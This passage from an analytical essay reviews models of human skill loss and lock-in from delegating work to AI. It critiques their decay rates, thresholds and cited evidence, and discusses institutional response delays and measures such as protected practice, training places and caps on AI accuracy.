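The equations alone have no threshold there. For any K below 1 they have two stable outcomes, full capability and full dependence, and full capability becomes unstable only when K reaches 1. Park and colleagues explain the lower figure by random variation, which pushes some of the simulated people over the boundary between the two outcomes. The starting point probably matters too, because the simulated people begin by delegating a tenth of their work and with a capability of about 0.8, already below that of an AI at 0.85. When Park and colleagues start the equations from a capability of 0.95 and 2% delegation, capability stays near its maximum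 for every K below 1.

Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI's test score by that of human experts and capping the result at 1. Averaged over four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law, K was 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If 0.85 is a real threshold, AI crossed it more than three years ago. The model does not date the collapse it predicts, because its time steps have no fixed length. Park and colleagues warn that test scores may overstate how well AI does real work, and they describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

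They also simulated a rule requiring a fifth of all work to be done without AI, like one AI-free day a week. At K = 0.9, the rule nearly doubled final capability, from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still less than a third of full capability.

A similar model points to a different kind of rule. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove that theirs has two stable outcomes, one with high skill and little delegation and one with low skill and heavy delegation. Better AI moves the boundary so that more people end up with low skill. But this happens only if people adjust how much they delegate according to how well the AI performs. If the share p is fixed, everyone ends at the same skill level, wherever they started:

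final skill = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

where Δ is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. With Δ = 2, an illustrative value, someone who always delegates a fifth of the work ends at 0.67 and someone who delegates half ends at 0.33. A department that fixed the share in its rota would still lose skill, but it could not tip into complete dependence.

### Decay rates from single results

Park and colleagues take their forgetting rates from four studies, using

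β = −ln(1 − loss)/time

The table gives their figures, with yearly rates and half-lives added.

| Setting | Loss and exposure | Rate as published | Rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with a chatbot | 17% over 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | Depends on how often sessions take place | Unknown |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 21% over 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | 1.04 | 8 months |
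| Finding the way with GPS | 30% over 36 months | 0.010 per month | 0.12 | 5.8 years |
| Flying with an autopilot | 38% over 240 months | 0.002 per month | 0.024 | 29 years |

The paper describes the rates as spanning a factor of about 25. That figure comes from dividing the school rate, 0.047 per session, by a rate of 0.002 per month, so it compares different units. Among the three rates that can be converted to yearly rates, the fastest is 43 times the slowest. The school rate depends on how often sessions occur, and would be about 2.4 a year with one session a week and 17 a year with one a day.

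Each rate is the formula's only unknown and comes from a single measurement, so the formula always fits perfectly and the fit is no evidence that the equations are right. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that one model's ability to describe such different settings is informative. Any curve with an adjustable speed could also describe them.

The losses themselves are also doubtful. The 17% in school mathematics, from Bastani's trial, measures what students failed to learn rather than what they forgot. For GPS, Park and colleagues infer a 30% loss from a correlation of −0.68 between people's use of GPS and the decline in their spatial memory. But a correlation measures how closely two things vary together, so it would be the same if every person's decline were ten times smaller.

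The 38% for pilots is the share who failed a test. Park and colleagues treat it as the share of skill lost, arguing that this works when nearly everyone could once pass. But if the pass mark is 80 and every pilot slips from 82 to 79, all of them fail after losing less than 4% of their score.

The colonoscopy figure is the only one of the four based on experienced people's measured results before and after they began using the technology. It comes from the Polish study, where forgetting probably played only a small part. The three-year Japanese study also contradicts it, because a decay rate of 1.04 a year would have left those doctors with only about 4% of their skill.

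### Falling mathematics scores

Park and colleagues ran a test with more data using PISA, where the average mathematics score fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. They fitted their capability equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using the spread of internet access as a proxy for delegation. The equation has three parameters and accounts for 94.6% of the variation.

That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the variation is between countries. Finland scored far above Indonesia throughout, so any model that starts each country at the right level will look accurate. The model needs 15 such starting levels, which are not counted among its three parameters. Park and colleagues prefer their model to two simpler ones because it scores better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. It scores 521, against 541 for straight lines and 547 for exponential decay, where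 lower is better. However, the simpler models' scores include a penalty for each country's starting level, and the 521 does not. With the same penalty, Park's model would score about 590, the worst of the three.

The timing does not fit well either. Scores fell by 11 points in the 15 years to 2018, while smartphones and the internet spread through most of these countries. They fell by another 17 points in the next four years, which included the pandemic's school closures. Most of the countries with little internet access in 2003, such as Indonesia and Turkey, were also poorer and had low scores, so they had more room to improve for other reasons.

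Park and colleagues accept that they cannot establish a cause. They think it unlikely that anything else would follow internet access so closely in 15 countries, but many things changed along with it, including how teenagers spend their time and who stays in school. Students took the 2022 test before ChatGPT came out, so even if technology did lower their scores, the scores cannot show what happens when people delegate to AI.

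### How long rebuilding takes

Whether a loss is practically irreversible depends largely on how long it takes to repair. Catrinescu derives a formula for this from Caosun and Aral's law. For someone who works entirely without AI, the time needed to climb from skill S to a required level Smin is

T = (1/k) × ln[(Smax − S)/(Smax − Smin)]

With k = 0.3 a year and Smax = 1, a person with a skill level of 0.4 needs about six years to reach 0.9, because the gap to full skill has to shrink from 0.6 to 0.1 and ln(6)/0.3 ≈ 6. With Catrinescu's own value of k, 0.2, it takes about nine years.

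Rebuilding time depends heavily on the skill level required. Reaching 0.8 takes 3.7 years, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 takes another 2.3. An employer who can manage with competent people instead of experts could therefore cut the rebuilding time by more than a third.

In this formula, people learn fastest when they have the most to learn, whereas in Park and colleagues' equation, people with almost no skill learn very slowly. The table compares the two for someone who stops using AI completely and needs to reach 0.9. It uses an illustrative learning rate of 0.3 a year for both.

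| Skill when practice resumes | Catrinescu's formula | Park and colleagues' equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 0.4 | 6.0 years | 8.5 years |
| 0 | 7.7 years | 22 years |

The two nearly agree for someone who has kept most of their skill and differ most for someone who has none. Park and colleagues go further and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their numbers do not support this. They estimate that climbing from zero to half of full capability takes about 2,000 time units, but solving their equation with the same values gives 92. The larger estimate applies the very slow initial rate of learning to the whole climb, although learning speeds up as skill grows. Their simulations give recovery times of 28 to 78 units. Recovery would take centuries only if each unit lasted several years.

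Everyone who enters a profession starts with almost no skill and learns within years, as long as someone can teach them. Park and colleagues' model includes teaching as part of a single constant, ε, and recovery takes nearly three times as long when ε is 0.01 as when it is 0.25. So the most dangerous loss may be the loss of teachers and training programmes.

Both versions treat relearning as if it were first learning, a weakness they share with Caosun and Aral's law. Six years is plausible for a trainee who has only ever reached 0.4, but probably too long for an experienced radiologist who has slipped to that level.

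### A date for governments

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, puts a date on irreversibility for public institutions. The paper defines capacity as an institution's ability to challenge and change what an AI recommends. Each year,

new capacity = old capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

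In Sahoo's simulation, an institution that delegates everything to AI and never uses its own judgement loses 17% of its capacity a year, a half-life of 3.7 years. As capacity falls, the institution delegates more. Below some threshold, rebuilding capacity costs so much compared with using the AI that no institution would pay for it. Capacity reaches that threshold after 15 to 20 years, though faster or slower rates of loss widen the range to between eight and 50 years.

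Sahoo does not give a value for the threshold, although the date depends on it. At a loss of 17% a year, capacity falls to half in under four years, to a fifth in about nine and to a twentieth in 16. If an institution delegated everything from the start, a date of 15 to 20 years would mean it could still recover with less than a tenth of its original capacity. Sahoo also does not specify how quickly delegation grows, so nobody could reproduce the date from the published equations.

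The main text of Sahoo's paper gives 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards, such as a public register where people can contest an AI's decisions. The paper's chart shows about 25 years with safeguards and 18 without, and in its sensitivity analysis safeguards add five to ten years. In all three, safeguards only delay the loss. Sahoo argues that preventing it would take larger changes, such as protecting budgets for long-term work and reserving some decisions for people.

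The yearly losses of 8% and 9% supposedly come from research on organisations and memory, but several of the cited works are about something else:

| What Sahoo cites the work for | The work cited |
|---|---|
| Complex cognitive skills fade by 10% to 20% a month | *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (2009) |
| Professional expertise fades by 5% to 15% a month | A 1989 article on learning a reaction-time task |
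| Organisations lose 10% to 15% of their capability at each change of role | *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity* (2021) |
| Britain's prison service lost about 8% of its capability a year after privatisation | *The Privatization Decision* (1989) |

The first title denies the kind of decay that Sahoo cites it for, and it concerns short-term memory rather than professional skill. The last book came out in 1989, three years before Britain opened its first privately run prison. Sahoo also converts monthly losses to yearly ones incorrectly, using a loss of 10% to 20% a month to support a loss of 9% a year. At those monthly rates, a skill would decline by 72% to 93% in a year.

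Sahoo checks the model against American federal spending on prevention, which the paper says fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. But the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was around 5% of the total. Spending on prevention is also a poor measure of whether officials can challenge an AI's advice. The model's estimate of 15 to 20 years is therefore best treated as the result of assumed rates and an unstated threshold.

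### Data that would tell the models apart

Lambiotte, Park and colleagues, Huang and Vishnoi, and Sahoo all describe the same loop. People who delegate lose skill, and as they lose skill, delegating looks better. The knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues has a similar loop, in which a shrinking stock of shared knowledge discourages further learning. Either loop can leave people stuck at a low level of skill or knowledge.

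In one version of Jolakoski and colleagues' model, a stable level of human ability disappears, while in another, ability rises and falls in cycles. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) finds that a workforce can split into a highly skilled group and a less skilled one when people differ in how well they judge unreliable AI output, because this affects how much effort they make and so how much they learn.

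Researchers would learn the most from measuring how skill recovers after AI is withdrawn. They could withdraw AI from groups that had lost different amounts of skill and test them every few weeks. If the people with the least skill improved fastest, that would support Catrinescu's formula, and if they hardly improved at first, that would support Park and colleagues' equation. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial had a suitable design, but its experienced doctors had no clear loss of skill to recover from.

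A company could test for hysteresis by paying for AI in some offices for two months and in others for two years, then letting staff decide whether to keep it at full price. If Lambiotte is right, most people in the first group would go back to working without it, and many in the second would not. The company would also have to test how well staff work without AI, since people might keep it only because they had learned to use it well.

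Huang and Vishnoi propose locating a tipping point by recording, over time, how much each person delegates, how well they do on randomly chosen tasks without AI, and how well the AI does alone. People who start on opposite sides of the tipping point should diverge, even if they were similar at first. Detecting this would require each person's results, because an average could hide the divergence. A department that already tests its staff without AI every year would only have to start recording how much each person delegates and scoring the AI on the same cases.

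## How much time there is to correct course

Models of lock-in show how people could become unable to stop relying on AI, but not how many years a real hospital or country has to correct course. That depends on what would make correction impossible and on how quickly institutions act once they know about a loss. Staff records and past cases give rough dates for some of this, but nobody has a sound way to date the rest.

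### What closes the window

The retirement of the last people able to teach a skill is the easiest deadline to estimate, because employers know how old their staff are. Suppose that from 2027 a country trains its new radiologists to read only with AI. It has 60 radiologists who can teach unaided reading, evenly spread over 30-year careers, and it needs 15 of them to run a training programme. About two retire each year, so the number falls to 15 in 2049. If rebuilding takes five years, it has to begin by 2044.

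That is the latest possible date on these invented figures, because teachers who use AI every day may get out of practice long before they retire. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of over-reliance on AI, also raises the possibility that some tacit and physical knowledge cannot be recovered once lost, in which case more trainees would not help.

Organisations can also lose the chance to correct course by dropping their fallback procedures, and this usually leaves a record. The US Navy stopped teaching its academy students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and ended all training in it in 2006, because ships had GPS. It is harder to say when reversing such a decision stops being practical. A hospital that removes the second reader from its rota can restore the post next month, but in three years it will probably have spent the money on something else.

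Competition limits how long firms have to correct course, but there is no known deadline. Suppose a firm has its staff work without AI one day a week to maintain their skills. If AI raises their daily output by 10%, the firm gives up about 2% of its total output. If AI doubles their daily output, the firm gives up 10%. A firm with a 5% profit margin could afford the first loss but probably not the second, unless its rivals did the same. The time available therefore depends on how productive AI becomes and how much of the gain competitors pass on in lower prices.

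Kulveit and colleagues add that governments unintentionally favor AI over human workers. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety and minimum-wage rules when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI. Governments could change that, so this date depends partly on policy.

The loss of influence is the hardest to put a date on. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers have an AI alternative to their members. Radiologists can refuse to work with a new system in its first year, because the hospital still needs them to read its scans. Ten years later, the same refusal might delay only the difficult cases. It could become too late to correct course even while plenty of qualified teachers remain, because nobody who wants them to teach has the power to arrange it. Researchers have not agreed on a measure of this influence or a threshold for its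 loss.

### The case that there is time

The optimistic case relies on the difference between having AI and reorganising work around it. In slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan contrasts the finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI with an estimate that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology reports that almost a year after OpenAI added its "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

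Those figures are from 2025 or earlier. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make a more current argument, based on the profession that has adopted AI fastest. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased code output eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. Releases rose less, they argue, because writing code was never the slow part. People still have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it, all of which requires a deep understanding of the system.

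Layoff reports in New York show little sign of mass replacement. Since March 2025, the state has asked companies that report large layoffs whether AI was a reason. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to report AI as a cause, but many executives seem happy to credit it in public.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think societies can choose to keep people in charge. Liability law already holds someone responsible for a faulty product, and professional rules do the same for a wrong diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

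The crane also shows why some losses need no correction. Nobody asks crane operators to keep lifting by hand, and few people miss being able to work out a square root on paper. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. In the later review, by Aimee Ellington in 2003, the clear gains came when students could also use calculators in the test. When they had to work unassisted, the results were mixed, but they did no worse than other students.

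Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, trace such worries back to the warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. They think so many false alarms should make people more sceptical of a new one. But they also think AI is different, because it can replace the reasoning itself, while writing and calculators left that to people. Students in the calculator studies, for example, still had to decide what to calculate.

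### The case that there is too little time

AI changes much faster than the institutions that would have to respond to it. According to figures in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the length of task that AI can complete with 50% reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows more than a hundredfold between one PISA test and the next. Employers usually need much better than 50% reliability, and the tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability are only about a quarter as long. But at the same rate, AI would make up that difference in two doublings, or about 14 months.

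AI has also overtaken experts within the time it takes to finish a degree. When researchers built a test of graduate-level science in late 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, the best models scored higher than the specialists. A student who chose a specialty in 2023 because AI was poor at it could have found that AI was good at it before starting their first job.

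Adoption is also fast by some measures. Americans took up generative AI nearly twice as fast as they took up personal computers, and the share of workers who do at least some of their work with AI rose from 16% to 21% in the year to late 2025. Singh and colleagues report that AI generated about half of new code at Google in late 2025 and about three-quarters in 2026.

Kulveit and colleagues worry most about a loss that damages the means of correcting it. This can happen in a single hospital. Other experienced radiologists are best placed to suspect that their colleagues are getting worse. If they are getting worse too, or have retired, the hospital takes longer to notice the problem and has fewer people who can design a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

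### Where the two sides disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a faster doubling rate changes little if the delay lies elsewhere. An eightfold increase in code produced only 30% more releases, so another eightfold increase might add little more. The other side also tends to overlook an advantage of slow adoption, which is that schools and courts can learn from the mistakes of software firms and screening departments if those delegate first. Schools and courts could then detect their own loss of capacity much sooner after delegating.

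But the time available to correct course starts running when work is delegated, so slow adoption mostly delays that start and gives no extra time to a department that has already delegated. Averages can also hide heavy use. If AI takes up 3.5% of all work hours and everyone who uses it delegates half of their job, then 7% of workers are delegating enough to lose a good deal of skill under Caosun and Aral's law.

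In software, the main question is how engineers acquire the understanding that Narayanan and Kapoor consider indispensable. If they get it largely by writing code, delegating the code will eventually weaken their ability to check it. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports this worry, because developers who learned a new library with AI did worst on questions about finding errors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a more encouraging dataset, in which developers asked coding agents to explain existing code more often than to write new code (19% of requests against 13%). But these developers had volunteered to share their records, so they may not be typical, and they may not have learned from the explanations they requested.

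Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they had introduced. This is good evidence that AI was not yet replacing those workers, but the cuts still reduce unassisted capacity, because the workers take their skills with them whether or not the AI works well.

Narayanan and Kapoor say firms have little need to fire people when normal turnover can reduce staff by as much in a few years. That is easier on existing staff, but it leaves fewer jobs for newcomers, as in the American payroll data.

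Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. AI already writes much of the code at one AI company, though engineers still approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that nobody can currently tell whether poorly supervised use of AI is increasing in high-stakes work, and call this one of the most critical gaps in the data. Until someone fills that gap, the optimistic case is stronger for whole economies than for occupations that have already handed most of a task to AI.

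### How long institutions take to respond

Past cases give a rough idea of the response delay, though none of them involves AI.

| Skill | Loss known | Remedy in force | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual flying, US airlines | January 2013 | March 2019 | About 6 years |
| Ship handling, US Navy | Early 2018 | 2019 | 1 to 2 years |
| Navigating by the stars, US Navy | 2006 | 2011 for ships' navigators, 2015 at the academy | 5 to 9 years |
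| Children's reading, Sweden | May 2023 | July 2024 | 14 months |

In aviation, how long it took to correct course depends on what counts as a remedy. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that flight data showed more manual handling errors, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand more often. If that advice counts as a remedy, the delay was close to zero. But three years later the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. A binding rule issued in November 2013 required simulator training in flying departures and arrivals by hand, but airlines had until March 2019 to comply.

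The rule also responded to a crash near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, in which the captain reacted wrongly to a stall warning. The delay was ten years, measured from the crash. It took that long even though fifty people had died and Congress had demanded better training, because regulators had to write a rule for a whole industry and airlines needed time to prepare the simulators and courses.

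The Navy could move faster because it runs its own training. In 2003 it replaced a classroom course for new ship's officers with computer discs to study at sea. It brought back some classroom teaching in 2012. After two collisions killed 17 sailors in 2017, the Navy tested 164 junior officers and had concerns about all but 27. It introduced a new ship-handling course in 2019, soon after the test but about fifteen years after the switch to discs.

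The other Navy case is less clear-cut. The Navy had decided to stop teaching officers to navigate by the stars, so nobody had to discover that they no longer could. It brought the training back largely out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. The five to nine years therefore include a period when the Navy saw no problem.

Sweden responded to a fall in reading scores without waiting for the years of research it can take to establish the cause. International test results published in May 2023 showed that the average score of its ten-year-olds had fallen from 555 to 544 in five years. The government partly blamed screens, paid for more printed books and strengthened pupils' legal right to textbooks from July 2024. The pandemic may have caused some of the fall, and it is too early to say whether the books helped.

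These four cases suggest a response delay of one to two years when an organisation controls its own training or a government accepts uncertain evidence, and five to ten years when a regulator has to change a whole industry. The true average is probably longer, because all four cases ended with a remedy, which leaves out institutions that knew of a loss and never acted.

### Ways to gain time

Some measures slow the loss, some speed up the response, and some keep the window open for longer.

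| Measure | Effect on the timetable | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected practice without AI | Longer onset delay, and often a shorter detection delay | Lower output today | Studies of pilots and of skill retention |
| Training places kept open | Longer window, because new teachers replace old ones | Wages and teaching time, years before any benefit | Workforce arithmetic, but no trial |
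| Retained experts | Longer window and faster rebuilding | Salaries and regular practice | Individual cases, such as submarine design |
| Reversible deployment | Shorter response delay | Spare staff and a second procedure | Very little |
| A pause, then a cap on AI accuracy | Recovery of shared knowledge, and a longer window | No AI advice at first, then permanently worse advice | One theoretical model |

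Protected practice has the best evidence, since airline pilots kept most of their manual skill with very little practice. It also keeps teachers able to teach. However, the share of output lost to it grows as AI improves. In a five-day week, one AI-free day reduces output by 10% when AI doubles what people produce in a day, and by 17.5% when AI multiplies it by eight.

Employers acting alone will probably not protect the right people. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a firm whose workers cannot leave keeps its least skilled workers most involved, because they improve most as a fallback. When workers can change jobs, the firm may favour those already nearly as good as the AI, since they care most about building their skills, and beginners could miss out. If workers largely ignore what a job teaches them, the firm invests less in everyone. *Cognitive Debt* therefore calls for required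 practice in high-stakes professions and a tax on AI use that rises as people rely more on AI.

A profession can preserve its ability to teach with fewer **training places** than its size suggests. The country in the earlier example needs 15 people who can teach unaided reading. If careers last 30 years, it can maintain that number by fully training one new person every two years. It would have to set aside enough scans for these people to learn and maintain the skill without AI. This would not provide enough radiologists to cope with a long AI failure, but the country could still correct course.

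No single employer has much reason to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere, and the economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive market will not do so. Governments can spread the cost, but the results depend on how they design the scheme. Britain introduced an apprenticeship levy on large employers in 2017, and the number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell by about a quarter the following year. Many employers later spent the levy money on courses for existing staff.

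Closing training places too early also has a downside. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. According to Narayanan's slides, radiology is now expected to grow for decades. If American medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, new radiologists would have started to run short in about 2025.

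**Retained experts** extend the time to correct course by almost a year for each extra year they work. If the last teachers retire at 68 instead of 65, that adds three years, provided they stay in practice. They may be most valuable as a reserve for other organisations, as the American submarine designers were for Britain. Robbins would add that many experienced people want to pass on what they know, so some may stay for less than it would cost to replace them. But they cannot extend the time indefinitely without trainees.

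**Reversible deployment** means introducing AI so that people can take the work back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends stricter controls for tasks whose effects are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, than for drafting an email. This recommendation is based on the effects of individual tasks. A department could treat every email as reversible and still lose the ability to write them, so it would also have to consider how delegation affects its staff over several years.

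The department would keep the old procedure up to date, rehearse it and avoid contracts it could not leave. It would also need enough staff to carry out the procedure. A screening programme that has let half of its readers go cannot return to double reading, even if those who remain have kept all their skills. With a tested procedure and spare staff, a response that might have taken years could take weeks, but most managers will find spare staff hard to justify while the AI works.

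### Pausing AI advice and capping its accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues derive the most drastic measure from their model of knowledge collapse. The authorities would first suspend all AI advice, so that people have to learn for themselves and shared knowledge recovers, and then allow AI back with a permanent limit on its accuracy. They can skip the suspension if shared knowledge is still plentiful. If it has fallen so low that it would keep shrinking even without AI, the suspension comes too late.

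The model shows that a pause of limited length is enough, but it doesn't specify how many years that would be. Policies in the model are also rated by average welfare over an endless future, so harm done during the pause doesn't affect the rating. A real government would have to answer to patients who lost access to good advice in the meantime.

Waiting lengthens recovery in the earlier invented example, in which shared knowledge starts at 100 and loses a tenth of its value each year. If the authorities want to bring the stock back to 80, recovery takes two years if they suspend AI in year 5, when the stock is at 75, but nine if they wait until year 16, when it is at 51. To hold the stock at 80 afterwards, people have to add eight units a year, so the cap must be strict enough that AI reduces their contributions by a fifth, instead of by 60% as before the pause.

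A regulator would have to set the cap on AI accuracy carefully. In the model, a collapse can sustain itself only if people respond so strongly to incentives that a 10% fall in the return on learning makes them cut their effort by more than a third. In that case, if people also share knowledge very widely, the best cap is between 80% and 100% of the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain. A cap set 25% too high would reach or pass that point.

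Kallel and El Louadi doubt that such a cap is feasible. No developer wants to make its product worse, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in a treaty that limits it. Accuracy is also hard to define, since the same system can be excellent at diagnosis and poor at dosage. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic, because many professions already restrict how their members give advice. They also point out that nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort when AI improves, and the argument for a cap depends on this.

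They prefer to improve how people share knowledge. AI could help with this, for instance by making it easier for doctors to publish reports on difficult cases. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that better sharing always helps, but in their model, when sharing is already wide, the AI accuracy that a community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of the number of people whose knowledge it pools. A community that pools the knowledge of 1,000 people would have to pool that of a million to withstand AI twice as accurate.

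Required training may be a better use of the time. If professional rules stop people from cutting their effort so sharply, the model no longer has a tipping point, and shared knowledge can recover from any level above zero. Very accurate AI would still reduce shared knowledge, but even a late response could help. Doctors and lawyers already have such rules, but most of the programmers who used to answer questions on Stack Overflow do not.
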